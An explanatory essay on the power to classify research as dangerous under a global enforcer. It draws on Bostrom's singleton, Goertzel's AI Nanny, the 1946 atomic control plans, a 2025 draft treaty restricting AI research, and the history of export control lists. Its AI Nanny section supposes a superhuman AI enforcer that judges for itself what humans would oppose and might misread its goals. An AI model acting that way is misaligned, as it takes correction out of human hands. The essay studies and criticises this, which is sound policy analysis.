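# Who decides which technologies are dangerous: the power to classify research under a narrow global enforcer

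## What a narrow global enforcer is and why it would have to classify research

A narrow global enforcer is a body, human or artificial, that could stop anyone in the world but whose mandate covers only catastrophic technologies, meaning those that could kill a large share of humanity or ruin its economy for years. No such body exists. The idea comes mostly from philosophers and futurists who fear that some future invention will make mass destruction easy. American officials drew up a precursor in 1946, in their plans for the international control of atomic energy.

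A narrow global enforcer is appealing as a compromise. Stopping all technological development would prevent new medicines as well as new weapons, while stopping none of it means trusting that no invention will ever be bad enough to end civilization. A narrow enforcer is supposed to avoid both problems, but it can do so only if someone distinguishes the catastrophic technologies from the rest and keeps doing so as science advances. The classification power is the authority to decide which technologies or lines of research count as dangerous and so fall under the enforcer. People who propose global enforcers have written a good deal about surveillance and force, but less about this power.

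### The singleton and the urn of inventions

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) gave the name "singleton" to a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could fend off any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom imagines that people might hardly notice a superintelligent machine in this role, because it could act "merely as a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions". He also warns against assuming that every singleton would share the habits of large human bureaucracies, such as the tendency to expand their own powers.

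A narrow global enforcer would more or less have to be a singleton, or be backed by one, since a state strong enough to defy the enforcer could also build what it forbids. The drawback of a singleton that Bostrom stresses most is that nothing outside it can correct its mistakes. When one country adopts a ruinous policy, others can overtake it, its people can leave, and ideas from abroad can return. If a singleton mistakenly banned a line of research, the ban would apply everywhere, and no country outside its control could show that it was a mistake.

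*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives a reason to want such an enforcer. Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed, or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck, and it has no way of putting a ball back. His hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, meaning that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point acquire capabilities that make its own devastation extremely likely, unless it first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition".

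The world is roughly in that condition now. Governments cannot reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly condemn. No mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. And human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double that of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression cut world output by at most about 15 per cent, and the economy recovered most of that loss within a few years. An enforcer that kept strictly to this threshold would have had little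 to regulate in the twentieth century other than nuclear weapons.

A black-ball technology could let any individual destroy a city, give states an incentive to strike first, or lead millions of people to do small harms that add up. An experiment might also go wrong the first time anyone tried it. Bostrom rejects halting technology as a general solution because a complete halt would do so much harm that it would itself count as an existential catastrophe. He argues that general protection would require policing that can intercept almost any forbidden act and global governance that can hold states to the gravest agreements. With both in place, most vulnerabilities would be under control and science could safely continue. The argument supports only those two capacities, and he notes that it gives no reason to make states cooperate "on a host of other issues". Bostrom leaves open whether the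 vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and he does not claim that such an enforcer would be desirable all things considered.

### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed making the enforcer itself an AI. It would hold off the Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, until people understood how to bring it about well. The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, perhaps by as much as humans exceed apes. It would have access to surveillance systems across the world and command a massive contingent of robots.

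The Nanny would be strongly inhibited from changing its built-in goals, from raising its own intelligence quickly, and from doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. The journal version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012), also allows for a Nanny that prevents the Singularity forever. The Nanny would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would have a mandate to prevent the development of technologies that threaten its ability to carry out its other goals.

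That last clause is broad, because it refers to the Nanny's goals and does not require the technology to be catastrophic. An encryption method that blocked the Nanny's surveillance would seem to qualify, and so might a rival scheme for distributing food if it interfered with those goals. The restraints do not help much, because the Nanny would itself estimate what a majority would oppose. It must also stay open-minded towards "intelligent, thoughtful humans" who think it has misread its goals, but it would presumably judge who those humans are. Goertzel concedes that it might misinterpret even the instruction to be open-minded. He answers the objection that the Nanny might fail to recognize a dangerous new technology by comparing it to a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. This may be a fair answer about competence, but it means that the people the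 Nanny supervises could not check its classifications.

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, describe four levels of AI Nanny, from lowest to highest: a surveillance network without much intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI, a large data-driven system, an "AI police" made of many narrow programs, and Goertzel's superhuman version. They also report an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making the Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of self-improving AI, which is a reason to prefer the lower levels. But a network without much intelligence can only enforce a list that somebody else has written, so humans would have to decide what goes on it. The list could also cover more than AI, since *Narrow AI Nanny*, a proposal for a non-superintelligent version, gives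 the system the job of preventing dangerous AIs "as well as other global risks".

### Why the mandate does not apply itself

An enforcer told to block catastrophic technologies has to act before a catastrophe happens, on things that are not themselves catastrophic, such as a laboratory, a shipment of material, a machine design or a draft paper. The futurist Ray Kurzweil faced the same difficulty with his milder proposal to give up only selected technologies. In a passage that Goertzel quotes, Kurzweil calls the "granularity of relinquishment" the most challenging issue to resolve.

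Agreement about which outcomes are terrible doesn't settle which research is dangerous. Nearly everybody condemns the destruction of a city, but whether a particular experiment makes that more likely is a technical question on which specialists may disagree and most people have no opinion.

Even an enforcer that policed only what people do with knowledge, and left research alone, would need someone to describe what dangerous preparations look like for each new technology. Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" works somewhat like this. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, algorithms classify what the wearer is doing, and officers intervene if it looks suspicious. Bostrom says the feasibility of such policing depends on whether observers can distinguish the dangerous actions from "behavior that we don't want to prohibit". The better the policing of use, the weaker the case for restricting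 knowledge, but the warning time may be very short. Bostrom imagines a biology laboratory publishing a result one week and a blogger turning it into a recipe for mass destruction the next.

If an experiment could itself cause a catastrophe by accident, a narrow global enforcer would have to judge the danger before anyone ran it. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the 1945 test did not ignite it. In effect, his staff had classified the test as safe beforehand. Later weapons scientists predicted that the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15 megatons, and the prediction was too low because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes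 would not contribute. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in the yield calculation and not in the earlier one about the atmosphere.

Most of what an enforcer would have to judge is also dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses. Bostrom tells researchers not to work on laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium that could make bombs easier to build, but only to "think twice" before speeding up DNA synthesis machines. In a note, he extends this suspicion to many refinements that make biotechnology easier for amateurs. This is reasonable advice for a scientist, but an official must either approve or refuse a licence application.

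### One mandate, several lists

The 1946 plans for controlling atomic energy tried to list which activities were dangerous. In March of that year, Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, and David Lilienthal submitted *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* to President Truman. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and run the "dangerous" activities and leave the "safe" ones to nations and private firms. In June the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a version to the United Nations, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), which failed, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) recalled in a review of its lessons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how scholars now use these plans to widen the range of conceivable rules for AI.

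An enforcer with a mandate to "prevent anyone from building atomic bombs" would turn it into a control list, an official list of items or activities that it bans or allows only with permission. The estimates of distance below come from the two 1946 documents.

| Activity | Distance from a bomb | Verdict in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan |
|---|---|---|
| Research on atomic explosives | The last stage | Dangerous |
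| Plants that make plutonium or enriched uranium | Perhaps 12 months after a state seizes one | Dangerous |
| Power reactors that burn denatured fuel | Two or three years after someone diverts the fuel | Safe, with some supervision |
| Uranium mining | Several years, for a country starting from nothing | Dangerous |
| Small research reactors on denatured fuel | No practical method, even with the fuel of many reactors | Safe |

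("Denatured" fuel is uranium or plutonium that producers have altered so that it still works in a reactor but does not readily make an explosive.)

Under the same mandate, the enforcer's list would grow with the time horizon it used. If it listed only what lies within six months of a bomb, the list would have one entry. At eighteen months it would have two, at three years it would have three, and at ten years it would include the mines.

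*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a weapon: getting the raw material, turning it into fissionable material, and using that in a bomb. Mining solves the first. The report did not use a single cut-off, since it listed mining but not denatured power reactors, although the reactors were closer to a bomb. It chose what to list partly by what was easy to police. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a danger signal, and inspectors need not guess what the miners intend, because in the report's words "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal".

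What goes on the list also depends on how likely a danger must be before the enforcer acts. The drafters judged denatured fuel safe because no known method could make an effective bomb from it directly, though they admitted that future methods did not look impossible in principle. An enforcer that acts only on probable dangers would leave those reactors alone. One that acts on a 1 per cent chance might well restrict them, and 1 per cent is not an absurd threshold. Bostrom supposes that if careful calculation had left a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, the leaders of the Manhattan Project would have thought it greatly desirable for humanity to wait at least ten years, though fear of a German bomb might have pushed them on anyway. An enforcer using that threshold would surely list laser isotope separation, and plausibly some of the laser physics behind it.

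The extreme case is Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. The mandate would stay the same, but to carry it out, a government would have to close every university physics department or confiscate the world's glass and batteries. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* recognized in 1946 that the actual problem of nuclear control had boundaries because uranium was indispensable, and that it would have been vastly more difficult if clay or iron could have been used instead.

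The length of the list therefore depends partly on physics, which nobody chooses, and partly on how likely and how near a catastrophe must be before the enforcer acts. A mandate about outcomes specifies neither threshold, so whoever sets them holds most of the power to classify research.

### Who moves the line

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warned that the line between dangerous and safe "will not stay fixed", and considered no agency worthy of confidence unless it could keep re-examining that line. TIME's *Faces to the Sun*, reporting on Baruch's speech, described keeping track of the shifting line as one of the Authority's prime functions. The report listed drawing the line in the middle of the range, where the division blurs, among the most difficult problems. It left open which changes would need the consent of individual nations, which could go to a body such as the Security Council,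 and which the Authority could make by itself.

They were more certain about what the Authority would have to know. Only the best-informed agency could tell dangerous work from safe work, so the Authority had to do its own research on atomic explosives, and Baruch asked that it have the sole right to do so. The reasoning is hard to fault, but outsiders would have little basis for disputing the Authority's judgment of whether explosives research is dangerous, because only the Authority could do any. A similar problem arose over denaturing before any Authority existed. A follow-up statement to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had to correct public misunderstanding of how much safety the method gave, and attributed the confusion to technical facts that the government could not publish for security reasons.

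The drafters did try to keep the Authority small and leave as much as possible to nations and private groups. On safety grounds, they saw "no reason at all for limiting" work with the radioactive tracers used in medicine and research. Three months later Baruch's version opened the use of tracers to nations and their citizens "under reasonable licensing arrangements from the Authority". The licence may have been a formality, but it moved tracer work from default-permit, where anyone may do research unless the enforcer has listed it as dangerous, to default-deny, where nobody may until the enforcer has approved it. Baruch's plan was default-permit for science in general and default-deny for nearly everything atomic.

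Controls can also be loosened by delisting, which means removing an item from a control list or relaxing its category, for instance when a feared danger turns out to be unreal. The drafters wanted a procedure that could either tighten or loosen control over an activity, but both cases they spelled out would tighten it. One was new materials that prove dangerous, and the other was "safe" activities that the Authority must withdraw from national hands.

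The matter is still unsettled eighty years later. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as an open question the minimum intervention in other countries needed to keep the world stable. It suggests that people could leave the answer to future superintelligent systems if an American national AI project succeeded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that its categories of restricted research would need updating as conditions change.

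Some argue that a standing power to classify research can stay narrow, as long as the threshold is high, the list is short and specific, and people outside the enforcer can challenge what goes on it. Others argue that it would become control over science in general, because almost any tool or finding lies on some path to a catastrophe, and whoever decides which paths are too dangerous ends up deciding what science may do.

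## A 2025 draft treaty that would let one body define forbidden AI research

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty to stop the development of superintelligent AI worldwide, possibly for decades. It is the most detailed text so far that would give a global body the power to decide which AI research is forbidden. No government has adopted it, and the drafters concede that the political will does not exist yet and that many of their numbers are guesses.

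### Superintelligence, and who counts as building it

Article II defines artificial superintelligence as an AI so far beyond human ability that "it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This is a very narrow mandate. Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, is much lower.

Nobody can tell in advance whether a training run will produce superintelligence, and finding out afterwards would be too late. The draft therefore also covers "dangerous AI activities", which include earlier steps towards superintelligence, and lets a technical body elaborate and modify the definition of those activities.

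The draft also presumes that developers who exceed its training limits without authorization are trying to create superintelligence. A firm that trained a very large weather model without permission would fall under this presumption. As with unauthorized uranium mines in the 1946 plan, inspectors would not have to prove intent. The presumption matters because Article XII lets states act on credible evidence that someone is aiming at superintelligence. They would normally start with sanctions, but could use cyberattacks or military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort.

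The definition of ordinary AI is much looser. It covers any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. The drafters admit that this is "possibly too broad" and say that it should not apply to spellcheckers or image recognition. They chose a broad definition because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to race ahead with some other method.

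### Two governments and a technical body

Article III puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The Council acts only by consensus. It appoints the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body to a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall the Director-General. Each Council member can veto any Technical Body decision. Other states can join the treaty, and the Council may invite some of them to its debates, but they have no vote unless they gain a seat.

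One of the Technical Body's seven divisions, Research Controls, would classify research from day to day. Every member state would send a representative to this division. The draft does not specify how the representatives would reach a decision.

The drafters argue that the agreement can respond faster if few parties must consent to changes, and that the United States and China lead in AI anyway. This is probably realistic, but it also means that those two governments would decide what everyone else may study.

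### Training limits and the list of approved techniques

Article IV limits training by counting floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Anyone may train a model with fewer than 10²² operations without asking permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform that many.

For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer's government must report the run beforehand and give the Technical Body access to the code and data. Training may start only after both American and Chinese on-site inspectors approve it in writing. The draft prohibits training above 10²⁴ operations, which the same sixteen chips would need two years to reach. For models that predate the treaty, it prohibits further training beyond 10²³ operations.

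The draft's upper limit would forbid people to train new models on the scale of some that were already in public use and had not caused a disaster. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and the drafters estimate that by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴.

The drafters say they would rather limit what a trained system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use computation as a measurable proxy. They set the threshold low to leave a buffer, since better algorithms make a model of a given size more capable. This seems sensible if one overly permissive decision could kill everyone, but it leads to some overclassification, where work is listed as dangerous even though it is not dangerous enough to fall under the mandate.

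Training runs in the middle band must also use only methods on an "AI Technique Whitelist", which the Technical Body writes and maintains. The draft gives no criteria for adding a technique. Engineers who found a better way to train a harmless mid-sized translation model would have to wait until the Technical Body listed it. The list would also help detect violations, because an unfamiliar method in a declared run would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

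The Technical Body may authorize exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. An exception can even allow a supervised run above 10²⁴ operations, unless a Council member vetoes it.

### Four categories of research

Limits on training would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to get more out of each operation. Article VIII therefore restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification", and lists four kinds:

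- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation needed to get there
- methods of spreading training over many places that would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities, or methods designed to evade the limits in Article IV
- advances in the manufacture of AI-relevant chips and their components
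- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips

The Research Controls division then classifies every restricted activity as Controlled or Banned. Governments must monitor Controlled research and open it to the division's review. They must prevent Banned research, and the draft forbids them to assist it, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it.

The article does not sort the four categories into Controlled and Banned. The treaty would restrict chip design, for example, without specifying whether a professor could still teach a course on it. The drafters' commentary assumes that research into more efficient AI chips would be banned. The division would settle such questions, and could also interpret the categories, redefine them, or move the boundary between Controlled and Banned as conditions change. The commentary cites the National Nuclear Security Administration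 as precedent for a body that makes such decisions day to day, since it decides exactly which nuclear information American law treats as "born secret", or secret by default.

### One change of definition, from day to day

Suppose a university group is working on ways to train large models across thousands of home computers, which the division has so far classified as Controlled research. The group gets a surprisingly good result. The Director-General decides that waiting would pose a security risk and moves the whole line of work into the Banned class.

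The change takes effect at once. Governments must stop the group's experiments and prevent anyone from publishing or teaching the method. Researchers and organizations can ask the division to modify its categories, but if it refuses, they have no court or independent panel to appeal to. Only states can use the formal dispute procedure, which is mainly designed for complaints against one another, and the Executive Council decides the outcome.

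The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The ban stays if China and the United States both agree, but if only China agrees, the work goes back to being Controlled.

This is a good safeguard for an emergency power, because a mistaken ban lapses if the Council does nothing. But the draft has no rule against reissuing a lapsed change. It is also unclear about non-urgent changes. Article III has the Technical Body "propose" them, while Article XIV lets it make them itself, subject to the Council's veto. If Article XIV governs, an ordinary change to the definition of forbidden research would stand unless the Council vetoed it, and so would face a weaker test than an emergency change.

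Delisting would be harder than listing in one respect, because either government could veto the removal of a ban that both had confirmed. The drafters regard this as a strength, since it protects the treaty against short-term pressure to relax it. Either government could also veto new bans it considered excessive, but this protects only research that Washington or Beijing cares about. The United States seems more likely to veto a rule that hurt Nvidia than one that hurt a computer science department in Brazil.

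A country that disagreed could withdraw with twelve months' notice. It would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment before leaving, and it could still face the same military measures if it then worked towards superintelligence.

### Watching the researchers

Article IX requires each government to set up or empower an agency that explains the categories to researchers and penalizes those who break the rules. The Research Controls division could arrange for American and Chinese officials to interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. These measures would apply to people who used to work on restricted topics and to people who now work in "adjacent areas".

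The number of people this covers depends on how far "adjacent" extends. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The relevant hardware companies employ around a million people, and perhaps tens of millions have some basic technical knowledge of AI. The drafters plainly have the smaller groups in mind, but someone doing permitted work could still face interviews because it resembled forbidden work.

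*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance. It reports an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to sixteen such chips unmonitored. Monitoring chips would therefore miss much of the research, so inspectors would have to watch people as well.

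Scher catalogues 28 possible mechanisms. Some are mild, such as protection for whistleblowers. Others include sting operations, lie detectors, monitoring software on researchers' work devices, and official review of research plans before work starts and of results before publication. He thinks prison sentences are plausible, and guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level.

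He leaves open which research the rules would forbid, but in one of his examples, an AI that screens a company's code might report that "this code implements a novel training algorithm, thus constituting restricted research". Article VIII, however, restricts only methods that would bring a significant gain towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed. A screening program can recognize novelty far more easily than it can predict significance, so in practice novelty might well become the test.

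Monitoring may also have to extend to people who only use AI. The 2025 draft concentrates on training because, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that existing models could advance AI research much just by running, but that has changed quickly. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect, and one mechanism he describes is to run classifiers over all user prompts and model outputs. He warns that such tools could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could damage research that nobody intended to restrict.

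### Why the drafters want to ban research at all

The drafters call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but defend it as a practical necessity. They argue that AI improves through better algorithms as well as more computation, so a treaty that limited only computation would leave algorithmic progress unrestricted.

The paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and the enforcer would have to monitor those too. Progress can also jump, perhaps with little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. An approach other than deep learning might also succeed with far less computation, in which case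 limits on chips would not help much.

The point about home computers is the strongest of these, because it compares two intrusions. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor everybody's computer, and think it would be morally undesirable to try. If the choice is between policing some thousands of specialists and policing everyone who owns a computer, the research ban is the smaller power. But this comparison assumes that the ban works. If research continued in secret, the enforcer might want to monitor home computers as well.

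### How narrow the restrictions are

The draft "permits and encourages" research on specific applications, such as medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. It would have little effect on a chemist who uses existing AI tools. The drafters hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", but accept that the restrictions within AI may have to be somewhat broad.

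The draft exempts work on specific applications only if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. Often nobody knows whether it will until the work is finished. Google researchers introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper whose main experiments were on machine translation. Under the draft, their project could have passed as a specific application until it succeeded, when the result would have been restricted. Article IX addresses similar cases by calling for secure arrangements to report and contain "inadvertent discoveries".

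The hope of sparing everything outside AI looks optimistic. Two of the four categories concern chips, and phone chips are made with some of the same processes as AI chips, so a freeze on better manufacturing would probably affect both. The drafters also want to be able to add other routes to AI if these seem likely to lead to superintelligence. One of their examples is connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain, which is mostly neuroscience.

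The clause about verification could cover the most research. The draft restricts training a model across many small sites, which is not itself catastrophic, because it would make the enforcer's job harder. Goertzel's AI Nanny had a similar mandate to stop technologies that threatened its ability to do its work. Many ordinary improvements in computing, including cheaper chips and better encryption, make inspection harder. The commentary already names research into consumer hardware that can train AI efficiently as a candidate for future restriction.

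The text narrowed as it developed. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI.

| Provision | Earlier version | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Restricts any improvement in the capabilities or efficiency of frontier AI | Restricts significant gains towards superintelligence and dramatic savings in computation |
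| AI paradigms beyond machine learning | Restricts all such research | Restricts research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Specific applications | No exemption in the article on research | Permits and encourages them |
| Monitoring of researchers | Employment and whereabouts | Employment |
| Executive Council | 15 members, who decide mostly by majority | The United States and China at first, by consensus |
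| Training runs in the middle band | Approved if the agency stays silent for 30 days, though it can extend the period | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |

The research categories are narrower, but fewer states control them, and silence from the authorities no longer counts as consent. Much of the narrowing also depends on how the Research Controls division would interpret the words "significantly", "dramatically" and "materially". Whether the list stayed narrow would depend on the people running the division and on two governments.

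### Objections and replies

MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026, responds to the common objection that states lack the will to enact such a treaty. It says that policies often lack political will until a crisis or a surge of public support suddenly changes that. This may be right, but rules adopted in a crisis are also likely to get less scrutiny, and the research clauses need scrutiny most.

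The 2026 essay *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* raises a different challenge. It accepts that an agency like MIRI's may be necessary, but argues that the more urgent a global problem is, the narrower the agency's mandate must be, because people will otherwise suspect it of being a pretext for wider control. The essay argues that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has succeeded largely because it sticks to nuclear matters. If activists had used the agency to promote feminism in Iran, the essay argues, they would have destroyed its credibility and ended up with a nuclear Iran.

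The draft does fairly well on this test, since it has a single purpose and forbids states from using enforcement as a pretext for regime change or for seizing territory or resources. But its drafters suggest that world leaders might refuse to lift the restrictions until they had also dealt with problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power. A body created to prevent extinction could then keep banning research because of unemployment. The essay also focuses mainly on the risk of agencies taking on new goals, but an agency can grow without changing its goal, by finding more research that bears on it.

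The drafters' commentary on Article XIV acknowledges that "overzealous actors" could impose misguided restrictions with little or no benefit, and recommends careful review. However, the full review applies to amendments of the treaty, while the Technical Body can change details such as the boundaries of restricted research more quickly.

The drafters also consider whether their plan would enable authoritarianism. They agree that governments could abuse researcher tracking and centralized AI hardware, but think the present course is far worse because the first people to control an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten of them, might hold unrivalled power. The version published in conference proceedings in July 2026 keeps this reply. It is a serious argument for accepting the risk, but it does not narrow the classification power.

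To limit abuse, they suggest multilateral controls, narrowly defined authority and transparency. The draft is weakest on transparency. A state that attacked a data centre under Article XII would have to publish a statement explaining the attack's purpose and naming its targets, but the Research Controls division could ban a line of research without publishing its reasons.

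## Export control lists and how they grow

MIRI's treaty is only a proposal, but governments have kept joint lists of dangerous goods for more than a century. Under export controls, anyone sending a listed item abroad must first get a licence from their own government. The lists cover weapons, dual-use goods, and much of the technical knowledge used to make them.

Export control lists restrict technologies much less than the bans in MIRI's draft would. Licensing officers approve most applications, and nobody needs permission to use a listed machine domestically. In 2024 EU governments authorized €77.6 billion of dual-use exports, or 3 per cent of the Union's goods exports, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). But the officials who write the lists have to decide what counts as dangerous, as a narrow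 global enforcer would, and successive lists show how their decisions changed.

### The contraband lists of 1909

*Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) traces the idea to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who in the seventeenth century sorted goods into those useful only in war, useless in war, and useful in both war and peace. Navies at war seized "contraband" from neutral ships, so neutral countries wanted a say in what counted. Peace conferences at The Hague in 1899 and 1907 failed to agree on common lists.

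The Declaration of London adopted three lists in 1909. Absolute contraband was military equipment, which a navy could seize on its way to enemy territory. Conditional contraband was dual-use goods, which a navy could seize only if they were going to the enemy's government or forces. Everything on the free list could pass.

According to Evans, the scheme failed mainly because a state could move goods to a stricter list without anyone else's agreement. During the First World War, essentially all trade became contraband. Raw cotton, for instance, was on the free list in 1909, but it was also used to make guncotton, a military propellant, and Britain declared it absolute contraband in 1915. The Declaration had never formally come into force, so its wording is only part of the explanation. Still, a country that tightened its list suffered little itself, since most of the harm fell on its enemy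 and on neutral merchants.

The League of Nations then sponsored conventions in 1919 and 1925 to license the arms trade worldwide, but too few states ratified them. The United States objected to a "system of control by the signatory Powers". The idea of a peacetime list survived, and such a list has no natural end, unlike contraband lists, which had applied only during wars.

### CoCom's expansions and cuts

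Around 1950 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep useful technology from the communist countries. It worked out of the American embassy in Paris and kept three lists, which it never published, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Unlike any of its successors, CoCom had the power to approve or reject individual sales, so France needed its approval to sell a listed computer to China.

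The members agreed about the adversary but disagreed about how closely an item had to be tied to military use to belong on the list. Evans draws on the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, who distinguishes two views. On the "economic warfare" view, armies depend on economies, so the allies should withhold anything that would significantly strengthen the Soviet economy. On the "strategic embargo" view, they should withhold only what would contribute directly and significantly to Soviet military power. Washington held the broader view from 1949 to 1958 and again from 1980 to 1984, while most European members preferred the narrower one throughout.

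The industrial list grew and shrank with this argument. Members expanded it after the Korean War, then cut it substantially in 1954 and 1958. The Europeans wanted the cuts because they traded more with the East and did not see themselves as in an arms race with it. The list then changed little for about twenty years.

A control list can get longer as it gets narrower, because exempting harmless machine tools takes more words than controlling all of them. Evans reports that this often happened at CoCom. The EU's list now runs to about 250 pages, but its length is not a reliable guide to how much it controls.

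The criteria did little to limit the list. *Finding Common Ground* (National Academies, 1991) describes the three kinds of item that CoCom identified as "strategic" in 1978: equipment designed for military use, unique technology of significant military help, and anything the communist countries lacked so badly that they could not close the gap within a reasonable time during a war. Under the third criterion, a fairly ordinary product could be strategic because Soviet factories were bad at making it.

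The largest cut came in June 1990, when the members agreed to replace the industrial list with a much more selective "core list" and to drop entire categories. Eastern Europe was turning from a target into a partner, and CoCom's weekly licensing meetings seemed unable to keep up with applications. Newly industrializing countries could also now make many of the listed goods, so the members had to either decontrol those goods or persuade the new producers to control them too.

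These were good reasons to shorten the list, but they had little to do with whether the goods had become less dangerous. They would rarely apply to a global enforcer, because no foreign suppliers would make its bans futile and no friendly governments would lose sales to countries outside the system.

CoCom, the committee that wrote the export controls, disbanded on 31 March 1994, more than two years after the Soviet Union dissolved. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* records that CoCom's 17 members had agreed in November 1993 to keep applying the controls until they could settle on a successor.

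### Four regimes and their growth

Four informal groups of governments now write most of the world's control lists. They decide by consensus, and each member puts the results into its own law and issues its own licences. The dates and contents below come from Evans.

| Regime | What members listed at first | What they added | Catch-all clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (1974) | Equipment and material made specially for nuclear use | Dual-use goods, in the 1990s | 2004 |
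| Australia Group (1985) | Five precursor chemicals for chemical weapons | Dozens of other precursors, then pathogens, toxins and production equipment | 2002 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | Missiles that can carry 500 kg, enough for a nuclear weapon, at least 300 km | Missiles for chemical and biological weapons, from 1993 | 2003 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) | Conventional arms and dual-use goods, partly inherited from CoCom | Newer technologies, such as surveillance software | A statement of understanding on unlisted goods |

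The Australia Group shows the growth most clearly. Fifteen governments formed it after the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq War and expected to need it only until a global treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, came into force. Members had to control five chemicals and could choose to control others on a "Warning List". In 1991 they agreed to control everything on that list. The following year they added 18 bacteria, 4 rickettsiae (bacteria that live inside cells), 25 viruses and 14 toxins, along with fermenters, centrifuges and freeze-drying equipment.

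The group continued after the treaty came into force in 1997. Evans quotes a count of 63 precursors controlled by the group, 24 of which are not on any of the treaty's schedules. Some governments outside the group have complained that these extra controls go against the treaty, which bars its parties from hampering peaceful chemistry.

That is more than a twelvefold increase, but from a very small base. Chemists knew of some 75 million substances when Evans wrote. He considers the group's lists small because it restricts itself to chemicals that weapons programmes are known or suspected to have sought. Among the four regimes, this seems to be the best example of a simple rule that keeps a list short. But the rule works by waiting until somebody has tried to misuse a substance, and an enforcer worried about a catastrophe that could happen only once could not wait for that.

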